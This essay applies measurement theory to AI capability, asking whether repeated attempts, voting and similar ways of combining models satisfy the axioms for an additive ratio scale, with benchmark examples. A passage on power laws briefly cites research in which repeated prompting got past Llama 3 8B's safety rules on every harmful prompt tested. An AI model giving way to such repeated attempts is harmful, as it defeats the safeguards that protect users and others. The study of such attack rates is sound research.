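# Why machine capability lacks an extensive concatenation operation

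## What joining rods does for the measurement of length

Measurement theory studies when numbers can stand for amounts of something, such as length, temperature or mathematical ability. One of its oldest findings is that some attributes have a physical counterpart to addition. Two rods laid end to end make a longer rod, and two weights placed on one pan of a balance make a heavier load. Measurement theorists call this kind of operation, which joins two objects into a third with the same attribute, *concatenation*. If the operation behaves enough like adding numbers, they call the attribute *extensive*, and "twice as much" then has a plain meaning that anyone can check.

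People now talk about the capability of AI systems, meaning how well a system can do tasks of some kind, much as they talk about length. They say that one model is twice as capable as another, or that capability doubles every so many months. Doubling a length is easy to explain, because joining two equal rods end to end makes a rod twice as long. It is much less obvious how one would combine two AI systems to double capability. One could let a model try again, have several models vote, split a job among copies, use more computation, or string short tasks into long ones. Some of these methods do improve results, but to tell whether they also add capabilities, one needs to know which features of rods make lengths add up.

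The worry is older than AI. *From Concrete to Abstract in the Measurement of Length* notes that people often read scores on educational and psychological tests as if somebody had already joined units together, and that they rarely state or test this assumption. Luce and Suppes write in *Representational Measurement Theory* that ability and achievement testers count the correct items and adjust the count to fit a bell curve, and that nobody has supplied axioms for the result. An AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models, usually rests on the same kind of counting. Researchers who evaluate search engines have also disputed what such scores mean, and *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) uses rods to explain the theory behind the dispute, as most treatments do.

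### A ratio without a ruler

Suppose someone has a heap of straight, stiff rods and no ruler. They can compare rods x and y by laying them side by side, flush at one end, and seeing which sticks out at the other. We write x ≻ y if x sticks out, x ~ y if neither does, and x ≿ y ("x is at least as long as y") if either x ≻ y or x ~ y. The person can also lay x and y end to end in a straight line, and we write x ∘ y for the resulting rod.

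Add a saw, and they can make copies. A copy of x joined to x gives 2x, another copy gives 3x, and so on. Theorists call the series x, 2x, 3x, … a *standard sequence*; the centimetre marks on a ruler are the example Luce and Suppes give. Now take a second rod y and count. Perhaps y outreaches two copies of x but not three, which is a crude result. Copying y as well gives a finer one. If ten copies of y reach past 27 copies of x and fall short of 28, then y is between 2.7 and 2.8 times as long as x. If a hundred copies of y fall between 271 and 272 copies of x, the ratio lies between 2.71 and 2.72. In general, for n copies of y one looks for the whole number m with

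mx ≾ ny ≺ (m + 1)x,

and the ratio then lies between m/n and (m + 1)/n, an interval that shrinks as n grows.

We can assign a number to a rod's length by comparing, joining, copying and counting rods, without knowing any length beforehand. In the simplest case, a rod y is twice as long as a rod x when y ~ x ∘ x′, meaning y is as long as x joined end to end with x′, a copy of x.

### The conditions

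Joining rods works as a way of adding lengths because the rods meet certain physical conditions. *Operationalization of Relativistic Motion* (2012) quotes the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who asked in 1887 what the physical joining of two objects must be like for us to treat their attributes as added together. The answer depends on the attribute. Weights go on the same pan, a second stretch of time must begin when the first ends, and lengths must lie in a straight line.

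In 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder turned Helmholtz's assumptions into a tighter set of axioms. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give six conditions that closely resemble Hölder's. For any rods x, y and z:

1. *Weak order.* Any two rods are comparable, so that x ≿ y or y ≿ x, and the comparison is transitive: if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z.
2. *Monotonicity.* Replacing a part by a greater one makes the joined rod greater. Luce and Suppes write this as: x ≿ y exactly when x ∘ z ≿ y ∘ z.
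3. *Positivity.* A joined rod exceeds each of its parts: x ∘ y ≻ x and x ∘ y ≻ y.
4. *Associativity.* The grouping makes no difference: (x ∘ y) ∘ z ~ x ∘ (y ∘ z).
5. *Restricted solvability.* If x ≻ y, there is some rod z so short that x ≻ y ∘ z still holds.
6. *The Archimedean condition.* Enough copies of any rod, joined together, exceed any other rod: for some whole number n, nx ≻ y.

A set of objects with an ordering and a concatenation that satisfy all six is an *extensive structure*. Hölder's method of proof then yields an *additive representation*, which is a way of giving each object x a positive number φ(x) such that

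x ≿ y exactly when φ(x) ≥ φ(y), and φ(x ∘ y) = φ(x) + φ(y).

The proof is essentially the counting procedure with its assumptions stated explicitly. It takes a rod u as the unit and defines φ(x) as the limit of the fractions m/n. Without the Archimedean condition, m might not exist, because copies of u might never add up to the length of x. Positivity ensures that each added copy makes the rod longer, so once the rod is longer than x, it stays longer. Associativity ensures that "27 copies" refers to a single length, whatever order they are joined in, and monotonicity lets us swap one copy for another inside a longer rod without changing its length.

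Additivity comes out of the same counts. If n copies of x span between m and m + 1 units, and n copies of y span between k and k + 1, then n copies of x ∘ y span between m + k and m + k + 2. Divided by n, the uncertainty is 2/n, which vanishes as n grows. (This step shuffles all the x's to one side, so it needs x ∘ y ~ y ∘ x. Luce and Suppes list that as a condition of its own; it is missing from Narens and Luce's list because it follows from the other six.)

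Order and joining determine the numbers except for the choice of unit. Suppose ψ is another assignment of numbers that respects both. For every n, the ratio ψ(x)/ψ(u) must fall in the same interval between m/n and (m + 1)/n as φ(x)/φ(u). The two assignments therefore agree on every ratio, and ψ is φ multiplied by a constant, as when metres are converted to feet. Scales with this property are called *ratio scales*. On a ratio scale of length, whether one rod is twice as long as another does not depend on the unit.

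Narens and Luce distinguish structural conditions for an additive scale from necessary ones. Restricted solvability is structural. It limits the theorem to collections rich enough for the proof to work, but additive scales can exist without it. *A Set of Independent Axioms* gives the example of a set of objects whose masses are all whole multiples of some unit. The set lacks the arbitrarily small pieces that solvability demands, yet one could surely measure those masses. The other five conditions are necessary, meaning that they must hold if an additive representation exists. One clear violation of any of them therefore shows that no additive scale exists for that ordering and that way of joining.

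Most of the necessary conditions can be tested directly. Cohen and Narens (1979) single out associativity as the crucial empirical axiom. Luce and Suppes class the Archimedean condition as not directly testable. If a thousand copies of x fail to exceed y, a million still might, so evidence against the condition has to come from some reason to expect a ceiling.

Rods don't satisfy the conditions exactly either. As Narens and Luce point out, rods join properly only on a flat platform, every platform has an edge, and pan balances collapse under large enough loads. In 1969, Luce and Marley extended the theory to operations that work for only some pairs of objects. Probability needs this extension. The probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, and that sum can't exceed 1. Many AI scores are success rates, but this rule adds the probabilities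 of exclusive events, not the scores of different models. Two models that each solve 60% of a set of tasks can't be joined into something that solves 120%.

### Joinings that do not add

The six conditions may look too obvious to be worth stating. They are not, and quite ordinary operations break them.

Tying the same rods together side by side, flush at one end, makes a bundle exactly as long as its longest rod. This operation also combines two objects into one, and it is associative. But a rod tied to its own copy is no longer than the rod alone, so positivity fails. The Archimedean condition fails too, because even a million copies of a short rod make a bundle shorter than a long rod. Monotonicity also fails, since replacing a one-metre rod with a two-metre rod doesn't lengthen a bundle that already contains a three-metre rod. Bundling therefore has no additive scale, although the lengths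 of the rods have not changed.

Mixing fails in another way. Narens and Luce mention the temperature that results when two gases mix in fixed proportions, which is a weighted average of the two. If the proportions are equal and we ignore complications about heat capacity, gas at 20 degrees mixed with gas at 40 gives 30, and mixing that with gas at 80 gives 55. Mixing the 40 with the 80 first gives 60, and then adding the 20 gives 40. The grouping changes the result, so the operation isn't associative. The mixture is also never hotter than its hottest part. Theorists call operations like bundling and averaging *idempotent*, because joining an object to its own copy changes nothing.

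Joining two identical objects leaves some attributes unchanged. Two identical blocks of lead weigh twice as much as one but are no denser. We can't tell from the word "capability" whether an AI system's capability is more like weight or density.

### Scales that carry less than ratios

If rods can be compared but not joined, numbers can still record their order, with larger numbers for longer rods. This makes an *ordinal scale*. For three rods, the numbers 5, 70 and 71 work as well as 1, 2 and 3. In the 1940s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed classifying scales by their *admissible transformations*, the changes to the numbers that preserve everything a scale represents. For an ordinal scale, any change that preserves the order is admissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the Mohs scale of mineral hardness as an example. It runs from 1 to 10,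 and the differences and ratios between its numbers have no meaning.

Luce and Narens (1981) call ordinal scales far too weak to be useful for measurement, because replacing the numbers with others in the same order can alter even a rate of change. If a score carries only order, one can redraw a steadily rising curve as one that speeds up or levels off without misrepresenting which of any two scores is higher.

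An *interval scale* sits between the ordinal and the ratio scale. Differences between its values are meaningful, but ratios of the values are not. Celsius is the usual example. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the scale is an arbitrary point rather than an absence of temperature. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. On the Kelvin scale, which is a ratio scale, they are roughly 333 and 303, so the hotter object is about 10% hotter. Ratios of differences are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The rise from 30 to 60 °C is twice the rise from 15 to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 54 and 27 degrees. Admissible transformations of an interval scale can multiply all the values by a positive constant and shift them by the same amount, while those of a ratio scale can only multiply them.

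Scientists did not develop the kelvin scale by laying hot objects end to end, and physicists and psychologists argued for decades over whether measurement has to begin with a joining operation. But no one disputes that a numeral on a dial or in a table of benchmark results doesn't establish what kind of scale it belongs to.

### "Twice" depends on how one joins

Even for length, two rods can be joined in some way other than end to end in a straight line, and the result still satisfies the conditions.

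Two rods can be joined by setting the second at a right angle to the end of the first and cutting a new rod to span the gap between their free ends. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new rod's length is √(x² + y²), where x and y now stand for the ordinary lengths of the two original rods. Rods of 3 and 4 metres give a rod of 5 metres, and two rods of 1 metre give one of about 1.41 metres, so ordinary lengths do not add under this operation. *Length Abstraction in Euclidean Geometry* (2024) states as a lemma that the distances from p to q and from q to r add up to the distance from p to r exactly when q lies on the straight line between p and r.

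When two rods are joined at right angles and the result is the rod spanning their free ends, the squares of the lengths add. Rods of 3 and 4 metres give a span of 5 metres, and 9 + 16 = 25. The span is longer than either part, so positivity holds, and lengthening a part lengthens the span. Joining a third rod gives √(x² + y² + z²) however the three are grouped, so the operation is associative. Joining n one-metre rods gives a span of √n metres, which eventually exceeds any length, although it takes more than a hundred rods to exceed ten metres. There is also always a third rod short enough to satisfy solvability. All six conditions hold, so Hölder's theorem applies.

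Joining rods end to end and joining them at right angles produce two scales of length, which rank rods in the same order but give different ratios between their lengths. A two-metre rod counts as two one-metre rods joined end to end, but as four joined at right angles. The philosopher Brian Ellis suggested the right-angle operation as a real alternative for measuring length, with its own unit, the "dinch", and held that only convenience and simplicity keep us from adopting it.

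Not all measurement theorists accept this. *Alternative Combining Operations in Extensive Measurement* (1998) objects that, given a particular theory of extensive measurement, replacing one operation with another changes more than the numbers. An earlier dissertation, *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* (1993), argues that on some theories of measurement only the joining operation conclusively distinguishes one extensive quantity from another, so right-angle joining would measure a quantity other than length. It also argues that even if dinches did measure length, they would be a bad alternative, because a science compatible with them would violate the invariance principles that physics now relies on. For example, a train moving at a steady speed covers equal distances in equal times when measured in metres. Measured in dinches from the station, it has covered 1 after the first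 minute, 4 after the second and 9 after the third, so its apparent speed depends on where the measuring started.

The second argument seems more persuasive, at least as a reply to the charge of mere convention, because so much else in physics fits with straight-line joining. But if Ellis was right, the ratio depends on which operation we choose, and if his critics are right, a different operation measures a different quantity. Either way, the claim that one thing is "twice" another has to include the operation.

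Like length, electrical resistance adds when objects are joined in the right way. Two 10-ohm resistors make 20 ohms when connected in series. In parallel they make 5 ohms, less than either resistor alone, and their conductance, the ease with which current flows, adds instead. AI systems can be joined in a great many ways.

### What an AI version has to supply

Like measuring length with rods, applying the theory to capability requires some objects, a way to order them, and a way to join them.

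The objects to be joined could be AI systems or tasks. If they are systems, the boundary of a system needs careful definition, because a trained model may perform differently with a web browser or with an hour to think. If joining two models means adding a program that merges their answers, then such assemblies must count as objects from the start. If the objects are tasks, the attribute is difficulty, or length in working time, and a further step is needed to get from the tasks to the systems that can do them. AI has one advantage over carpentry, since a standard sequence needs perfect copies and developers can copy a model exactly.

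The ordering, whether by capability or by difficulty, must not presuppose a score. Laying two rods side by side shows which is longer before anyone assigns a number. Ranking two models by their benchmark totals requires the numbers first, and those depend on which tasks the benchmark's makers happened to include. If one model solves 60 tasks out of 100 and another solves 30, the first has solved twice as many. Add 40 easy tasks that both models solve, and the totals become 100 and 70, so the first total is no longer twice the second, although neither model has changed. A head-to-head contest, in which a judge picks the better of two pieces of work, comes closer to the comparison of rods. Models with uneven skills are already hard to order, since one may write better code while another translates better, and then neither is at least as capable as the other until someone decides how much each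 skill counts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physical comparisons show only approximate equality, which is not transitive. If a test can't detect gaps of less than two points, model A may tie with B, and B with C, even though A clearly beats C. Comparisons of rods have the same problem, but finer instruments nearly eliminate it.

The joining operation must be something an engineer can actually carry out, and its description must not mention the numbers it is supposed to justify. Defining A ∘ B as "whatever system has the sum of the scores of A and B" would guarantee addition but teach us nothing about A or B. The joined system must also have capability in the same sense as its parts, or it couldn't be compared with them.

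Once the objects, the ordering and the operation are specified, whether each of the six conditions holds is a question of fact. Five of the conditions are necessary, so a candidate fails if it violates any of those five.

| Condition | What to ask of an AI candidate | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | Can one rank any two objects, single or joined, without contradiction and before scoring them? | There is no single scale to add along |
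| Monotonicity | Does a better part always make a better whole? | A part's contribution depends on its company |
| Positivity | Does the whole always beat each part, even when the parts are copies? | Joining can add nothing, or do harm |
| Associativity | Does the result stay the same however one groups the parts? | "Ten copies" does not name one amount |
| Restricted solvability | Is there always an object small enough to fit inside a gap? | The standard proof stalls, but an additive scale may still exist |
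| Archimedean condition | Do enough copies of a weak object overtake any strong one? | Copies hit a ceiling, and counting them measures nothing above it |

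## Repeated independent attempts by copies of one model

The simplest way to get better results from a model is to run it again. Language models produce text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a wrong answer on the first attempt and a right one on the second. Suppose that models A and B each attempt a task without access to the other's work, and that a perfect checker keeps a correct answer if there is one. The two attempts and the checker form the joined system A ∘ B, which fails only if both attempts fail. Joining A to a copy of itself gives A two attempts. Of the candidate concatenation operations, this one is closest to laying rods end to end.

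### On a single task, attempts add

Let p be a model's chance of solving the task in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, both fail with probability (1 − p(A)) × (1 − p(B)). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we can define

λ = −ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the minus sign makes the result positive. Then λ(A ∘ B) = λ(A) + λ(B). A success rate of 50% gives λ = 0.69, and 75% gives 1.39, which is twice as much, because two attempts at even odds succeed three times in four. By the same reckoning 99% is twice 90%.

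For one fixed task, and for models that solve it sometimes but not always, the operation meets every condition on the checklist. We can order the models without using λ by running them side by side many times and counting which succeeds more often. Replacing a part with a better one lowers the chance that every part fails (monotonicity), and so does adding any part (positivity). That chance is a product, so the grouping of the parts doesn't affect it (associativity). The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which eventually drops below any positive level, so 459 attempts by a model with a 1% success rate are more likely to produce a success than one attempt by a model with a 99% rate (the Archimedean condition). Solvability requires very weak systems, which are easy to make. For example, a system that runs A only when a die shows six has a sixth of A's success rate.

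Hölder's theorem therefore applies, and λ is a ratio scale. "B is twice A" means that one attempt by B succeeds as often as two attempts by A. Anyone with access to both models can check this claim.

The attempts have to be independent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is only an upper bound when attempts are correlated, as they might be if they all relied on the same faulty search result. The set-up also has to stay fixed. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) treat p as a property of the whole evaluation, so changing the compute limit or the scoring program changes the quantity that p refers to.

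### One scale for every task

Suppose that on task 1, A succeeds 20% of the time and B 36%. Two attempts by A both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so at least one succeeds 36% of the time, and B is exactly twice A. On task 2, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 60%. The values of λ are 0.693 and 0.916, so B is only 1.32 times A, and two attempts by A succeed more often than one by B (75% against 60%).

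For a single number to describe B relative to A, the ratio has to be the same on every task. Call that ratio c(B), and use A as the standard, so that c(A) = 1. Then λ(B, t) = c(B) × λ(A, t) for each task t. The last factor no longer depends on B. It describes how easily the task yields to the standard model, so we can write it as e(t), for ease. The same reasoning applies to every other model M:

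λ(M, t) = c(M) × e(t).

Conversely, if λ is the product of a number for the model and a number for the task, the task's number cancels from every ratio. A common scale therefore exists if and only if λ meets this *factoring condition*. Two models and two tasks are enough to test it, since λ(A, 1) × λ(B, 2) must equal λ(A, 2) × λ(B, 1). In the example the products are 0.20 and 0.31, so the condition fails.

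Standard statistical models of test scores are based on a different assumption. One is the Rasch model, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits to language models' answers along with two others. It makes the chance of success, p, a logistic function of the language model's ability minus the task's difficulty. The ratio of two language models' odds of success, p/(1 − p), is then the same on every task. On task 1 the odds are 0.25 for A and 0.5625 for B, a ratio of 2.25. On a new task that A solves 90% of the time, the Rasch model predicts 95.3% for B, while the factoring condition predicts 99%. If the Rasch model is right, one attempt by B is equivalent to about 2.2 attempts by A on tasks that A solves 1% of the time, and 1.3 on tasks that A solves 90% of the time. A benchmark that fits the Rasch model well therefore violates the factoring condition, unless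 all the language models are equally able.

Telling the two apart takes many attempts at each task, because a single pass or fail barely constrains p. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for example, uses 2,048 responses to each of 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and compares models problem by problem. That many attempts are enough to estimate a true success rate of 1% to within about 0.4 percentage points.

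### Coverage is an average, and averages do not add

Most studies report *coverage*, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves, also known as pass@k. The usual method is to run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out the chance that k attempts drawn at random from those n include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With two successes in ten attempts, a draw of three includes a success 53% of the time. Averaging these chances over all the tasks gives the coverage.

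Averaging success rates across tasks prevents scores from adding over repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the other half, for a score of 10%. A second attempt raises the success rate on the first half to 36% and leaves the rest at zero, so the score becomes 18%. A model that solves every task 10% of the time also scores 10%, but a second attempt raises its score to 19%. After ten attempts, the two models score 45% and 65%. Models with equal scores can therefore have unequal scores once each is combined with a copy of itself. This violates monotonicity, so no rescaling of the scores can make them add. The gap after two attempts, one percentage point here, equals the variance of the first model's success rates across tasks.

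The shortfall is much larger in real benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in the hardest tier in each of two runs, and eight in the two runs together. If the problems had been equally hard, the two runs together would have solved about eleven. (One run used a web app and the other used Epoch's own software, so they weren't exact copies.) On the easier tiers, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5. One run solved 29% of the problems, two together solved 35%, and all 32 together solved 46%. If the problems had been equally hard, two runs would have solved 50% and 32 runs practically all of them.

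The best-known study of repeated attempts, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), used models that are weak by current standards. It sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The share of SWE-bench Lite problems that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the share for the tiny model Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Many copies of a weak model can therefore exceed a stronger model's average score, even though the copies' scores don't add.

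Newer models seem to gain less from extra attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten attempts each a tenth as long, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts, any success |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
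| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

On all five benchmarks, the gain from splitting computation across attempts tended to shrink with newer models, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Because the design holds total computation fixed, it can't show what ten full-length attempts would have added.

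### Power laws from mixed difficulty

Brown and colleagues also noticed that coverage often approximately follows exp(a·kᵇ), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. When coverage is high, the share of tasks left unsolved therefore falls roughly as a power of k. This is puzzling because, on a single task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with k.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why the average failure rate follows a power law even though failure on each problem falls exponentially with repeated attempts. They confirmed the exponential fall using records of the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and of repeated attempts to talk AI systems out of their safety rules with 159 harmful prompts. The power law comes from averaging over problems with very different success rates.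 Suppose the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Early attempts solve the easy tasks, and most of those that remain have tiny success rates. In general, if the share of tasks with a success rate below x shrinks like xᵇ as x approaches zero, the average failure rate shrinks like k⁻ᵇ. Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. The theory also explains why the failure rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell faster than any power law. Every prompt got past its safety rules within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of near-impossible prompts to slow the fall.

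Under a power law, copies don't add up the way rods laid end to end do. In the evenly spread example, applying −ln(1 − p) to the coverage gives 2.3 for nine attempts and 4.6 for 99, so eleven times as many copies only double the value. The exponent also depends on both the model and the set of tasks, so the same model would have a different exponent on a benchmark with a different share of very hard tasks.

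Extrapolating such curves is risky. Singh and Singh proved that n attempts per task generally can't determine coverage for more than n attempts, however many tasks the benchmark has. Using Brown and colleagues' published records of 10,000 attempts per problem, they examined what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem could have concluded about coverage at 1,000 attempts. For one model on MATH, the highest possible failure rate was more than 2,600 times the lowest. Forecasters can narrow this range by assuming how difficulty is distributed across tasks, but then the forecast depends on that assumption.

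### Curves that shift and curves that cross

Coverage curves allow an indirect test of the factoring condition. If B is twice as capable as A on every task, then k attempts by B match 2k attempts by A on every task, and therefore on any average across tasks. The two curves must then differ only by a horizontal shift when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts.

Brown and colleagues found roughly this within families of models. Within each family, such as Pythia, Llama or Gemma, the curves for different model sizes had similar slopes and nearly coincided after a horizontal shift. This is the most encouraging evidence for a common scale. But two models that excel at different problems could still have identical average curves, so matching curves are necessary but not sufficient for the factoring condition. Members of one family also tend to share training data, which makes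 similar strengths more likely.

Curves that cross are harder to reconcile with a common scale, because a sideways shift puts one curve ahead at every number of attempts. A model's curves from before and after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, sometimes cross. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that on AIME problems the before and after curves of a 7-billion-parameter model crossed at 64 attempts, while those of a 32-billion-parameter model did not cross. A natural explanation is that training made the smaller model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without raising its low chances on the others. If so, the ratio of λ after training to λ before training differs from problem to problem.

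Some crossings rest on little data. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compares two training methods for the same model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. One method leads by 10.0% to 6.7% with a single attempt, and the other leads by 50.0% to 46.7% with 256 attempts, so each lead amounts to one problem.

Repeated runs of one model can match another model's total score without solving the same problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the hardest tier as 38%, and ten runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 together also solved 38%. But the ten runs solved a problem that no model had solved before, including GPT-5.4 Pro, so the two sets of solved problems differ. The matching totals therefore don't show that the Pro version is ten times as capable as the ordinary one. The ten-to-one ratio applies to the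 totals on these 48 problems, and the ratio on any one problem could be quite different.

### Tasks that the weaker model never solves

If A never solves a task, its λ on that task is zero, and so is the combined λ of a million copies of A. Any model that sometimes solves the task has a higher λ than any number of copies of A, which violates the Archimedean condition. A zero λ can also rule out a common scale, which requires λ to be the product of a factor for the model, c(A), and a factor for the task, e(t). If that product is zero, either c(A) is zero and A can't solve any task, or e(t) is zero and no model can solve this one. So λ doesn't factor this way if A solves another task and B sometimes solves this one.

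Many tasks are like this. In the study by Brown and colleagues, no Pythia model solved any problem from CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, in 10,000 attempts per problem, although Pythia-160M solved more than half of the MATH problems at least once. Gemma-2B solved 7.1% of the CodeContests problems at least once. Singh and Singh report from the same records that even the much stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems.

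Ten thousand failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.03%, so they don't prove that p is zero. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) points out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the solution. If a program picks each of 100 word fragments at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it needs about 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts to hit one particular answer. The Archimedean condition then holds formally, but the ratio it gives has no practical use. Many systems also discard very unlikely fragments as they write, which can make the probability of an answer exactly zero.

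Epoch AI's experiment with GPT-5 ran into the same uncertainty. The organisation picked ten problems that GPT-5 had missed in all 32 runs and gave it another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. Epoch noted that a problem with ten steps, each with a 50% chance of going right, takes about 709 attempts for an even chance of a solution, so 132 failures are only weak evidence that GPT-5 can't solve a problem. Later models did far better. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on a corrected version of the same tiers. The correction matters because a correct solution is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, and Epoch's audit had found errors in 42% of the original problems, according to Digital Applied (2026).

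Testing a model on open mathematical problems, with its proofs checked by computer, avoids the trouble with answer keys. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes repeated attempts by GPT-6 Astra at 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The model had to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

| Problem | Successes | Attempts |
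|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 548 | 1 | 3 |
| 571 | 1 | 3 |
| All others | 0 | 172 |

Problem 74 presents the opposite difficulty to a task that a model never solves. If Astra always succeeds on it, its λ there is infinite, but six successes in six attempts are compatible with any success rate above about 61%. Most of the other problems had only two to five attempts, and three failures in a row still allow a success rate of up to 63%. Budgets and software also varied between attempts, so the attempts were not strictly made by copies of one object. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by late October, so at least some of the problems Astra failed to solve in these attempts were solvable. A handful of attempts is too few to determine whether Astra's chance of solving them was zero or merely small.

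### Imperfect checkers

A perfect checker is part of the operation of joining attempts, just as a flat platform is part of the operation of joining rods. Lean, which checks formal proofs, is close to a perfect checker, but most programming benchmarks rely on unit tests, which run the code on a few inputs and can pass a program that fails on others.

Suppose that on each attempt a model has a 20% chance of a correct program and a 5% chance of a wrong one that passes the tests. The system returns the first program to pass. Of the programs that pass, 80% are correct, so n attempts yield a correct program with probability

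0.8 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ).

The weaker model's success rate is 20% with one attempt, 35% with two, and 75% with ten, and it never exceeds 80%. No number of attempts is enough to match a model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. An imperfect checker can therefore violate the Archimedean condition on a single task, whereas a perfect checker would satisfy it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They generated at least 200 programs per task on the first and 50 on the second, accepted those that passed the ordinary unit tests, and judged the accepted programs with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not match a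 single attempt by GPT-4o.

Adding another copy can make the system worse, so positivity fails. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program one point and subtracted points for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and with a high enough penalty it is zero. The models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

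Many tasks have no automatic checker, so something else has to pick the answer. On *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of difficult web searches, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 9.3% of the questions correctly with one attempt. With sixteen attempts, at least one was correct on 38.3% of the questions, but the best practical rule for choosing among them, taking the answer the model was most confident in, reached 24.6%. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap on coding and tool-use tasks with up to 16 attempts, and neither voting among the answers nor using GPT-5 as an outside judge closed it.

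Several runs of a weaker system can do worse than one run of a stronger system, even if a correct answer is always selected when any run produces one. *PANINI-DR* (2026) compares two systems that answer questions by searching through documents. One run of the weaker system got 61.3% of 150 questions right, and at least one of eight runs was right on 70.0%. One run of the stronger system got 73.3% right and used slightly less computation than the eight runs together.

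## Voting, averaging, merging and routing between models

Extra attempts at a single task add up because a checker picks out the correct answer. Most questions have no checker, so people need another way to get one answer from several models. They can let the models vote, average their predictions, merge their weights into one new model, or send each task to the model that seems most likely to solve it.

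### Majority votes

The case for voting goes back to 1785 and the French mathematician Condorcet. The modern version of his *jury theorem* concerns an odd number of voters and a question with two possible answers. It assumes, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, that the voters are equally accurate, better than chance and independent of one another. Adding voters then makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. Three voters with accuracy p produce a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

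p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, and with nine such voters the figure rises to 73.3%. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) apply the theorem to people who consult several AI systems. They calculate that the majority of fourteen independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, would be right 93.8% of the time, with a coin toss to settle ties.

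A concatenation joins two objects, but a vote between two models is only as accurate as the average of the two. Both are right with probability p(A) × p(B), and when they disagree, a coin toss picks the right answer half the time. Together, these cases give an accuracy of (p(A) + p(B))/2. Voting can help only when there are at least three models.

With more members, the grouping matters. Suppose nine voters, each right 60% of the time, split into three groups of three. Each group's majority is right 64.8% of the time, and a final vote among the three groups is right 71.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a single vote among all nine. Five correct votes always win the single vote, but they lose the grouped vote if they fall three, one and one across the groups. Four correct votes can win the grouped vote if they fall two, two and none, but this happens less often when voters are usually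 right. So voting isn't associative, even under Condorcet's ideal conditions.

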